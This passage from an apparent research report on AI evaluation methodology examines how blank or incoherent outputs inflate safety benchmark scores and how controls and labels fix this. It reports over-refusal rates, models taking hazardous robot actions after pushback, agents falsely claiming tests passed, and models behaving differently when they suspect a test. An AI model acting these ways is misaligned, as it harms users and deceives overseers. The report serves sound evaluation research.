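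Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples if the labelled outputs are a random sample of those being evaluated. If the labels instead come from an older system that succeeds only 30% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would pass 42.5% of its outputs, an overcount of 0.125. Subtracting that overcount would give 0.475 for the new system instead of 0.53. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 0.53, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

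A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate stays close to the human pass rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges suggested by the labelled outputs. This adds some bias but reduces noise, which helps most when labels are scarce. Another version makes separate estimates for outputs on which the judge is more and less confident. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. It should suit a mixture of blanks and plausible wrong answers, if the judge is more confident about the blanks.

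| Method | Source of the human labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen | Any system's outputs | The judge's error rates are the same for the labelled and tested outputs |
| Prediction-powered inference, PPI++ | The tested system's outputs | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
| Shen and colleagues | The tested system's outputs | The sample is random, and the error rates lie within the estimated ranges |
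| Jain and colleagues | Outputs of several older systems | Each judge's error rates are the same for every system |

Jain and colleagues fit the error rates of all their judges at once. With human labels for five systems, their largest error in estimating a system's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. That is a good result, but they could check it on only six systems, because no others had human labels.

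Li's study tested more demandingly whether judges' error rates stay the same, and found that they do not. The better an agent was, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches (an average rank correlation of 0.82). When Li corrected each new agent version's score with the previous version's error rates, the average error in the measured difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, and 59 of 60 comparisons became less accurate.

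The formula's denominator explains much of this. Suppose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.25, so the denominator is 0.25. If a new version succeeds 60% of the time and the judge accepts its failures 5 points more often than before, those extra acceptances raise the raw pass rate by 2 points. Dividing by 0.25 turns that error into 8 points.

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can also rank the models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave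 an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

No formula could help much here, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when either rate is low or differs between models. A developer comparing two versions should label both versions' outputs on the same items. In Li's study, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 such pairs of labels narrowed the confidence interval by only about 5%.

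### What to do about a high floor

Researchers disagree about what to do when an empty string scores 0.30, and none of these corrections settles the question. Wang, Li and colleagues, who built BenchJack, treat any score above zero for a null agent as a flaw, while *JudgeSense* recommends only that developers report the score. Fan and Yoon remove expected credit within the scoring formula. A developer could also drop the items with high floors.

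Subtracting the floor is the easiest option, and it corrects the impression that a score of 0.62 is far above the floor. But it subtracts the same number from every system's score, so it can't fix a wrong ranking. A ranking can be wrong when floors differ between items. In the next example, a blank reply scores 0.60 on item A and 0 on item B, and a perfect answer scores 1 on both.

| System | Item A | Item B | Average | Average minus 0.30 | Item A dropped | Each item rescaled |
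|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

X earns 80% of the credit available above the floor on item A and 20% on item B, while Y earns 20% and 60%. If the items matter equally, X is better. Y has the higher raw average because item A leaves less room for scores to differ. Subtracting the average floor doesn't change this, and dropping item A discards the evidence in X's favour. Rescaling each item before averaging puts X first, but rescaled scores are very noisy on items with high floors. With a floor of 0.90, one misjudged criterion worth 0.10 can move an item's rescaled score from 0 to 1.

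Even this fails if some systems leave more answers blank. Suppose a rubric gives a blank reply 0.30 on every item because it includes criteria such as "if the answer gives a dose, the dose is correct", which a blank reply passes and a wrong answer fails. Systems X and Y below do equally well on the easy half of the items. On the hard half, X attempts answers and earns a little credit, while Y leaves every answer blank.

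| System | Easy half | Hard half | Average | Average minus 0.30 | Blanks scored as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After subtracting a blank output's score, Y is still ahead and X looks no better than an empty string. Subtraction is valid only if every output contains the same undeserved credit as a blank one. X's answers don't, so subtraction penalises X for credit it never received. Scoring blanks as zero fixes the ranking, provided that a partly right answer is worth more than no answer, but it would not catch a system that writes "I'm not sure" instead of leaving a blank.

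Dropping items also changes what a benchmark measures. If a developer dropped the 19 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that an idle agent passes, an agent that approves too many requests would look better than it is. The remaining 31 tasks would also give confidence intervals about 27% wider, other things being equal.

Rewriting the rubric is usually best, because it removes undeserved credit only from the outputs that received it. The developer then has to grade every system's stored outputs again, and the new scores aren't comparable with published ones. Changing only the scoring formula takes less work but may not be enough. If a rubric contains only penalties, *Autorubric* starts the score at 1 and deducts for each fault, so an empty answer can get full marks.

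For an old benchmark that no one will regrade, reporting both numbers is the realistic choice. The average floor alone does not reveal the errors in these two examples, so readers also need the floor for each item and the number of blank outputs from each system.

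## Why inaction and incoherence can look safe

A blank reply to a medical question should score zero. But in many safety tests, the judge checks for harmful content, so even a perfect judge must give a blank reply the best possible score. Comparing a system's score with the floor then no longer works. If a blank reply and an ideal refusal both score 1, calculating the rescaled score from the previous section requires dividing by zero.

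### From "did no harm" to "is safe"

People who read a good safety score as evidence of a safe system rely on an argument like this:

1. The system did nothing harmful in the test.
2. A system disposed to do harm would probably have done some harm in the test.
3. Therefore, the system is probably not disposed to do harm.

The judge can establish only the first premise. The second depends on whether the test gave the system an opportunity to do harm that it was able to take. That premise is false for a program that returns an empty string and for a model that can't produce a coherent paragraph.

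Incoherence can make a harmless output much weaker evidence of good dispositions, as the formula for strength of evidence from the start of this report shows. Suppose a careful system avoids harm on 98% of test items, and a capable system with bad dispositions avoids it on 40%. A harmless output is then about 2.5 times as likely to come from the careful system as from the other (0.98 ÷ 0.40), if both were equally likely to be the one tested. An incoherent system with bad dispositions might avoid harm on 95% of items. The ratio then falls to about 1.03 (0.98 ÷ 0.95), so a harmless output is almost no evidence of good dispositions.

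A short test can also give a capable system too little opportunity to behave unsafely. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) tested tool-using agents against a simulated user who tried to lead them into breaking a policy. GPT-4o did something unsafe in 5% of runs when the conversation ended after one turn, and in 22% of full conversations, which averaged about 15 turns. Mistral Large 3's rate rose from 18% to 58%.

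One could reply that people sometimes want a model to refuse. If someone asks for help with a chemical weapon, the model should give none, and it makes little difference to the public whether it declines politely or outputs nonsense. This reply works if the claim is only that the current system will do little harm of this kind. That claim doesn't need the second premise, because it concerns what the system does and not why.

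But developers usually also want to claim that the system can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it will stay safe after further training or with better tools. Inaction is poor evidence for either claim, just as the idle agent's passes on τ-bench were poor evidence that it could apply the ticket rules.

### A base model that looked honest and harmless

In *RSI Arena*, for example, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They tested the resulting assistants on four safety benchmarks, along with the base model itself and NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant made from that base model.

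MASK measures honesty under pressure to lie. FORTRESS and StrongREJECT measure help with harmful requests. BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit answers based on social stereotypes.

| Benchmark | Better score | Base model | NVIDIA Instruct | Ten trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Higher | 83.6 | 61.6 | 60.3 to 72.2 |
| FORTRESS risk | Lower | 9.6 | 48.5 | 17.9 to 57.3 |
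| StrongREJECT | Lower | 16.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 to 43.6 |
| BBQ | Higher | 17.0 | 83.0 | 71.4 to 93.3 |

On MASK and FORTRESS, the base model beat NVIDIA Instruct and all ten trained models. Huang and colleagues say this is because it seldom answered coherently. It hadn't even learned to end its answers. The BBQ result supports their explanation. BBQ gives credit only for correct answers, and the base model scored 17.0, well below the 33 expected from guessing randomly among three options.

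The scoring rules of both benchmarks explain how incoherence helps. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to be taken as true. Each item includes a prompt that puts the model under pressure to make a false claim, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Separate neutral questions establish what the model believes. A judge works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares them. If the model evades the question under pressure, or has no consistent belief, the program records this separately but does not count it as a lie. The honesty score is

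1 − (number of lies ÷ number of items).

A model that returned a blank reply to every prompt would therefore score 100%. Evasion also raises real models' scores considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the items, so it scored 73.4%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the items, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score came from evasive answers and missing beliefs.

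Ren and colleagues have a good reason for this rule, because they set out to measure lies and evading a question is not lying. They also publish each model's shares of honest, evasive and dishonest cases. The problem arises when someone reports only the single score and readers take it as a measure of commitment to honesty.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 prompts written by people who specialise in finding weaknesses in safeguards. For each prompt, experts wrote a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful content. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a related benchmark that covers Korea, defines its risk score as the weighted share of questions answered "yes". Under a rule like this, incoherent text gets a risk score of zero, because it contains none of the harmful content and the judge correctly answers "no" to every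 question.

The base model's scores were a poor guide to how the ten models trained from it would behave. The agents' instructions didn't mention safety. Once the models could answer questions, all ten had higher FORTRESS risk and lower MASK scores than the base model. The simplest explanation is that a model that can answer has many more chances to give a bad answer, though training may also have changed the models' dispositions.

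Incoherence may also distort comparisons between assistants. In a second round of training, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash improved its MASK score from 63.0 to 79.3, the largest gain of the ten. But its StrongREJECT score worsened from 2.6 to 24.5, and it gave no readable choice on 1,877 of 5,000 BBQ questions. If it also answered MASK's questions less clearly, that could explain some of the apparent gain in honesty.

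### Always answering "unsafe"

When a test measures whether a model can recognise danger, the trivial strategy is instead to raise the alarm every time. On R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" beats five of 21 models because the main score is F1 for the "unsafe" label.

Let p be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that labels every record "unsafe" finds all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. A share p of its alarms are right, so its precision is p. Then

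F1 = (2 × p × 1) ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p).

In the version that Wang and colleagues audited, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p = 0.527, and labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 1.054 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Five models scored lower, with F1 values between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. On a dataset with 90% unsafe records, the same constant answer would score 0.95.

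F1 does not directly count harmless records that a model labels correctly. Balanced accuracy does, because it is the average of two shares, the share of unsafe records labelled correctly and the share of harmless records labelled correctly. A model that always gives the same answer, whether "unsafe" or "safe", scores 1 on one share and 0 on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the value of p.

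| Model | Harmless records recognised | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 97% | 0.702 | 0.76 |

The F1 for Llama-3.1-8B is calculated from the other two columns. Llama-3.1-8B calls almost everything unsafe, while o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm but misses nearly half of the unsafe records. Both have F1 scores close to that of the constant answer. Reporting only the share of harmless records recognised would be no better, since a model that never raised an alarm would score 100%.

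### Outputs that fit no category

Some outputs are so malformed that the grader can't tell what the model was trying to do. Wang and colleagues had this problem with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Each model produced 300 outputs, of which between 38.7% and 100% were valid, depending on the model. InjecAgent's usual score is the share of valid outputs in which the agent resisted the attack.

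Wang and colleagues also calculated the score twice more, counting every invalid output first as a successful attack and then as safe. If v is the share of valid outputs and r is the usual score, the results are

lowest possible score = v × r

highest possible score = v × r + (1 − v).

The gap between them is 1 − v, so each invalid output widens it by the same amount.

| Model | Valid outputs | Score on valid outputs | Invalid counted as attacks | Invalid counted as safe |
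|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Nova-Pro | 275 | 60.4% | 55.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |

Nova-Pro resisted attacks almost twice as often as Llama-3.1-8B when both gave valid outputs. But if invalid outputs count as safe, Llama-3.1-8B scores ten points higher, entirely because so many of its outputs were invalid. GPT-4.1-nano has a higher usual score than o3-mini, but its range includes o3-mini's score, so these data don't show which is more robust.

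Dropping the invalid outputs also affects models unequally. More capable models tended to produce more valid outputs (a rank correlation of 0.55), so the usual score tends to exclude more outputs from weaker models. In this audit, the treatment of invalid outputs changed the size of InjecAgent's correlations with other measures but not the overall conclusions. Reporting the range is safest because it assumes nothing about the invalid outputs, but for a model like Llama-3.1-8B the range is too wide to be very useful.

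On AgentHarm, an incompetent agent can earn credit for safety even when its output is valid. The score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. The grader also records whether the agent refused, but this doesn't affect the score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Given Llama-3.1-8B's record on InjecAgent, its top AgentHarm score may be partly due to trouble using the tools rather than refusing to do harm.

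### Useless answers that count as harmful

The opposite error occurs when a grader counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. Some early tests identified refusals only by searching for words such as "sorry". Knight and colleagues point out that a model can apologise and then give harmful help, which such a search would miss. The search would also count a page of nonsense as a dangerous answer.

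Papers that proposed new ways to get around models' safety training often reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) found that the usual graders greatly exaggerated how well these methods worked. Their explanation is that methods which get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but its answers are often worthless to someone who wants to do harm.

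StrongREJECT addresses this with prompts that ask for specific harmful information, so a vague answer isn't enough, and a grader that measures how much useful information a response provides. Souly and colleagues report that the grader's scores agreed with human judgments better than those of earlier automatic graders.

The results from *RSI Arena* show the difference this makes. The last column of the table below divides each model's StrongREJECT score by the share of requests it did not refuse, assuming refusals score zero.

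| Model | Requests not refused | StrongREJECT score | Average score of unrefused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39% | 16.9 | 43 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 43.6 | 95 |
| Trained by Grok 4.7 | 37% | 34.4 | 93 |
| Trained by Muse Spark 1.3 | 36% | 31.4 | 87 |

A grader that counted only refusals would rate the base model as slightly more dangerous than the models trained by Grok and Muse Spark. StrongREJECT rates it as about half as dangerous as those models, because many of its answers were of little use.

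StrongREJECT is still in use. Huang and colleagues ran it in October 2026, and Wang and colleagues used its prompts in their audit. Newer tests can be more specific. FORTRESS, for example, uses a separate rubric for each request instead of a general grading prompt, and the rubric questions concern whether a response adds anything to what a person could easily find elsewhere.

Measuring how useful a model's answers are corrects the estimate of present harm, but it also makes an incompetent model look safer. The base model failed to refuse 39% of harmful requests, and its low score might not last if someone made it more capable. The StrongREJECT score is the better measure of how much harm the current model can do, while the refusal rate is more informative about what it might do if its answers improved. However, an incoherent model may fail to refuse a request simply because it didn't understand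 it.

### Benign twins

The most common remedy is to test harmless requests as well, because a model that refuses everything does perfectly on harmful requests but fails all the harmless ones. XSTest and OKTest consist of handwritten prompts that look dangerous but aren't, in the style of "How do I kill my Python threads?" OR-Bench and PHTest contain more such prompts, generated automatically.

Wang and colleagues ran XSTest on models from 2024 and 2025. Every model refused at least 83% of the harmful prompts, so those prompts barely distinguished the models. Refusal rates varied more on the harmless prompts, of which Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%.

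Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with over-refusal (−0.01). This is some evidence that over-refusal doesn't explain AgentHarm scores in general, although the sample is small, and Claude 3 Haiku's second-best score might suggest that AgentHarm rewards indiscriminate refusal. The correlation also doesn't cover agents that tried to do harm and failed.

A general set of harmless prompts may cover different subjects from the harmful ones. Knight and colleagues therefore wrote a benign twin for each FORTRESS prompt. One harmful prompt asks for a modernised version of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the thieves disable the security systems, and its twin asks only for an account of the original robbery. A model that refuses anything about robbery will fail the twin.

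| Model | Average risk | Benign twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06% |

These models are old, but their results show why both numbers matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk but refused more than one in five harmless twin requests. The risk score for o1 was about eight points higher, but it refused only a quarter as many. In *RSI Arena*, the trained model with the lowest FORTRESS risk, from Step 5 Preview, refused 22.8% of the twins, while NVIDIA Instruct refused 2.4%.

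A developer who counts refusals on benign twins can still miss an incoherent model. Nonsense isn't a refusal, so a model that replied to everything with nonsense could score zero for both risk and over-refusal, the best possible result on each. To catch this, the developer has to measure whether the model answered the harmless requests.

Asif and colleagues do this with tool-using agents. They report how often an agent completes tasks that the policy allows, in addition to how often it does something unsafe. Their summary score matches the geometric mean of the permitted tasks completed and the prohibited actions avoided:

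√(permitted tasks completed × (100 − unsafe completions)).

The table compares this with an ordinary average of the same two numbers and adds an imaginary agent that refuses everything.

| Agent | Unsafe completions | Permitted tasks completed | Ordinary average | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 84.0 | 83.1 |
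| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 50.0 | 0 |

The choice of average hardly matters for the real agents. But an arithmetic mean would place the agent that refuses everything almost level with Mistral Large 3. The geometric mean gives the refusing agent zero, and would do the same for an agent that outputs nothing.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% of the benign twins closely matched to the adversarial tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B completed 98%. Asif and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate (98%) and over-refusal rate (9%) on the twins add up to 107%, although each run should receive only one label. The two rates may have different denominators.

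### Competence gates and coherence filters

A competence gate counts a system's safety score only if the system first shows it can do the kind of task involved. Wang and colleagues used a simple version on R-Judge, excluding models with fewer than 90% valid verdicts. The gate removed Qwen3-32B, which gave unreadable output 21% of the time. In a later round it removed GPT-5, which gave a valid verdict on only 20.1% of the records. GPT-5 was surely capable of the task, so a gate based on output format can exclude a model because of a problem with the test setup. Developers should inspect the invalid outputs before concluding that a system is incompetent.

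A gate can also apply to each question separately. MASK checks whether the model has a consistent belief about each question, but it counts questions without one in the model's favour. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. One has beliefs on 90% of the questions, so it lies on 45% of all questions and scores 55%. The other has beliefs on 20%, so it lies on 10% of all questions and scores 90%. Scoring only the questions on which each model has a belief would give both 50%, which better reflects their equal tendency to lie.

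Ren and colleagues leave out items on which a model has no consistent belief when they compare lying with how much models value honesty. The same adjustment could matter for their finding that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Larger models also had consistent beliefs more often and therefore more opportunities to lie, which could account for some of the correlation.

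Coherence filters do something similar for open-ended answers. Researchers have used them in studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. A judge rates each answer for coherence and alignment, and the researchers drop the incoherent answers before calculating how many are misaligned. Without this step, training that damaged a model badly enough could appear to reduce its misalignment.

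Filtering out incoherent answers changes what the score means. If 60 of 100 answers are incoherent and 8 of the other 40 are harmful, the model gave a harmful answer 8% of the time overall and 20% of the time when it was coherent. The 8% figure is better for estimating how often users will see harmful answers, and the 20% figure is better for judging the model's tendencies. Even the 20% figure can mislead, because the questions that a damaged model still answers coherently may not be typical. Evaluators should therefore compare two models on the questions that both answered coherently, and report the number of dropped answers next to the result.

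The same concern applies to steering vectors. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised the MASK score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The incoherent base model in *RSI Arena* beat NVIDIA Instruct by 22 points on MASK, so a large gain doesn't by itself show that a model has become more honest. The steering methods are meant to preserve coherence, and the gain may well be real. The share of explicitly honest answers before and after steering would be stronger evidence than the number of lies avoided.

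### Separate labels

All of these remedies are easier to apply if the grader records what happened instead of only whether harm occurred. Asif and colleagues give each run one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate. Indeterminate is for runs with no clear result because of a technical failure, such as a broken tool. The labels don't clearly cover an agent that stays silent or writes nonsense while everything else works. A fuller scheme could add labels for such agents and for those that try to do something and fail.

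| What the system does | Request it should deny | Request it should fulfil |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the request | Unsafe completion | Safe completion |
| Tries and fails | Failed unsafe attempt | Failed task |
| Refuses | Correct refusal | Over-refusal |
| Gives a blank, incoherent or off-topic reply | Non-responsive | Non-responsive |
| Can't finish because of a technical fault | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

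Reporting the share of each label would let readers calculate whichever score suits their purpose. For example, a failed unsafe attempt could count as harmless in an estimate of present harm, but as a warning sign in an assessment of the risk from a more capable successor.

An evaluation that gives credit for refusing needs a definition of refusal that excludes silence. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests how agents handle information remembered from earlier sessions. By default, it counts every refusal as a failure. A second scoring rule counts a refusal as a pass in the two categories where refusing is correct: when an agent might reveal one user's information to another, and when it might break an earlier instruction such as "do not send". To pass this way, an agent must make no tool call and must also write a refusal, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit. The paper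 reports results under both rules.

Evaluations should also label the cases where the judge fails to grade a response. Huang and colleagues had to use a different judge for StrongREJECT and FORTRESS because the service running their first judge refused to grade some harmful responses. If they had counted those responses as harmless, some of the worst answers would have raised a model's safety score.

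## Whether no-op controls can work for open-ended safety evaluations

Benign twins and separate labels work when someone can say in advance which requests a system should refuse. Other safety evaluations are more open-ended. A judge may read a long record of an agent's work and decide whether the agent deceived anyone, or one model may question another at length in search of any flaw. There are five good reasons to doubt that no-op controls can work here: silence is rarely neutral, an inert reply changes the rest of a conversation, a judge can easily recognise a no-op, positive controls may require dangerous text, and the behaviour may be too rare to measure.

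### When silence is the misconduct

Some misconduct consists of doing nothing. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 environments in which a model can act against people's wishes. In some, the misconduct is an action, such as leaking information, while in others it is an omission, such as not escalating a security incident or not sending an email the user asked for. An agent that does nothing would never misbehave in the first kind of environment and would always misbehave in the second, so its average score would depend on the mix of scenarios and would not measure safety.

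An empty reply therefore can't serve as a neutral baseline, but the evaluator can apply the no-op to the scenario instead, by removing the hazard and letting the system respond normally.

### SayDo: the same instruction with and without a hazard

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests models that control robots. Each of its 11 tasks combines a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, a lab worker asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge. One item is a bottle of Salmonella culture, and the fridge is for reagents only. The control for this task has the same scene and instruction, but the bottle holds sterile medium, so the robot should do as the worker asks.

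Alt tested six models across 11,480 episodes in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. If a model declined a hazardous task, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models carried out the hazardous action in 14% of episodes in the imagined-robot chat and 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from the three models with public weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%.

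The next table combines the two settings in which the model controls the robot step by step, one with text descriptions and one with the simulator. The percentages come from Alt's counts.

| Model | Harmless task completed | Hazardous action before any pushback | Hazardous action, including after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 64% | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 49% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 28% | 64% |
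| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 1% | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 4% | 4% |

On the hazardous tasks alone, the GPT models look almost perfect, but so would a robot that never moved. The harmless tasks distinguish the models from such a robot, but they also show that the GPT models left between a fifth and about a quarter of these tasks unfinished. Caution doesn't explain all of this, because a robot command had failed beforehand in 72 of the 194 unfinished harmless episodes across all models. Excluding those episodes, the GPT models left 18% and 20% of harmless tasks unfinished, and the others left between 1% and 7%.

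Before any pushback from the operator, Qwen3.8-27B's rate was 64% in the hazardous episodes, compared with 90% on harmless tasks, so the hazard did make it more cautious. The pushback then removed most of that caution, raising the rate to 86%. The 86% and 90% figures can't be compared to measure the hazard's effect, because the operator pushed back only in the hazardous episodes.

In the two step-by-step settings, a program reads the outcome from the simulation. The other four settings don't simulate any movement, so Gemini 3.8 Flash graded those answers with a rubric, without seeing the prompt or the setting. To check the grading, Alt labelled 50 of the 12,658 answers Gemini graded, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 48 (96%). But Gemini had called only three of the 50 unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those. As Alt acknowledges, the check provides little evidence about whether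 an "unsafe" verdict is right.

Both disputed answers concerned a candle under a curtain. Excluding the candle task, the rate of hazardous actions still rises from 11% in the imagined-robot chat to 47% in the simulator, so errors on that task don't explain the increase. Labeling equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts would be a better check. Alt could also have the judge grade records from the step-by-step settings, where a program has already identified 547 unsafe episodes.

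### Conversations that diverge

In the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, a simulated user writes each message in response to the agent's last reply. If the agent returns a blank reply, the user may rephrase the request or invent a reason for urgency. By the fifth turn, the blank agent and the real one are in different conversations, so comparing their final grades no longer isolates the effect of any single factor.

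This problem is serious for inert replies but smaller for changes to the scenario. If two runs start out identical except for the hazard, any later divergence is part of the hazard's effect. Similarly, patients in a drug trial may exercise more because they feel better, and the trial still measures the total effect of giving them the drug. But the evaluator can't attribute the effect to one particular turn. The simulated user must also follow the same rules in both arms, a requirement SayDo's pushback doesn't meet.

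An evaluator can isolate one decision by keeping everything before it fixed. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took records of real agent sessions, cut each one just before the agent did something undesirable, and had nine other models write only the next turn. Every model saw the same history. On average, 26.7% of their turns passed.

An evaluator can easily turn such a record into a matched pair. If an agent retried a failed job without reading the error log, the evaluator can edit the history so that the agent has already read the log, and then compare the next turns. Grading a blank turn would also be useful, because one of the behaviours tested is claiming that tests passed without running them, and a blank turn contains no such claim.

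Freezing the history limits the test to a single turn, which can't reveal misconduct that develops slowly. The histories also come from points where an agent had already failed. The pass rate of 26.7% therefore doesn't show how agents usually behave.

### Suspicion that differs between the arms

Removing a hazard to create a control may also remove the clue that made a model suspect it was being tested. If that suspicion changes the model's behaviour, the control and the original test differ in more than the hazard.

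In SayDo, visible reasoning suggested suspicion in 14% of hazardous episodes and 10% of harmless ones. This comparison is distorted because the GPT models rarely returned their reasoning, and did so more often in harmless episodes. Among the three models that always returned it, the figures are 20% and 14%. The direction of the difference also varied. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested suspicion more often in the harmless version of the imagined-robot chat (80%, against 61% in the hazardous version), but less often in the harmless version when the model wrote out a whole plan for the robot (22% against 57%).

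DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that 15-point difference and is 8 points more common in one arm, it would shift the comparison between arms by roughly 1 point. In the planning setting, where the gap in suspicion was 35 points, the shift would be about 5 points. These shifts are small next to most of the effects in the study, but a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

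Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in three Claude 4.5 models. Threatening the model, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, at most doubled the odds that it voiced suspicion. For example, doubling the odds would raise a 20% rate to 33%.

Evaluators can reduce the difference by making both arms look ordinary. Alt started each hazardous episode with one or two innocuous tasks because models in early versions often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately. Evaluators should also report suspicion separately for each arm. Dropping runs in which the model suspected a test is riskier, since the remaining runs in the two arms may no longer be comparable.

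### Recognisable controls and dangerous text

Judges easily recognise inert outputs. In Li's study, judges that rejected every empty patch still accepted many failed ones. Testing a misconduct judge on a blank transcript is likely to be just as uninformative.

Controls in the scenario avoid this because the same system writes full replies in both arms. They also let an evaluator test the judge by attaching replies from the harmless arm to the hazardous scene and checking that the verdicts change. For example, "I've put the bottle in the fridge" is a safe report if the bottle holds sterile medium and an unsafe one if it holds Salmonella. The scene determines the correct verdict, and nobody has to write anything dangerous.

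Swapping scenes doesn't work when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a chemical weapon. A positive control then has to contain such instructions or use a substitute, such as a bread recipe with a rubric that treats each step as forbidden. This substitute tests whether the judge finds listed content in a long answer, but not whether it recognises dangerous chemistry.

A substitute would also miss cases where the judge returns no label. When Alt used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to look for suspicion in the models' reasoning, the judge returned no label for 1,779 records, nearly all because its provider's content filter had blocked the request. An evaluator who works with dangerous material needs to test the judge on at least a few real examples, under suitable security, to find out whether it will grade them.

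### Rare behaviour

Suppose 1% of transcripts contain misconduct. The judge catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 transcripts, it flags 95 of the 100 real cases and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of 293 flags, or 32%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

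| Prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

If 1% of transcripts were harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of flags to be right. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 harmless transcripts with no false flags.

This arithmetic supports using controls as much as it counts against them. Without a control, a reader who saw that the judge flagged 2.93% of transcripts might believe that misconduct is almost three times as common as it is. In a control arm where misconduct is impossible, the judge flags 2% of transcripts. With that as the false-positive rate, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the true rate of 1%.

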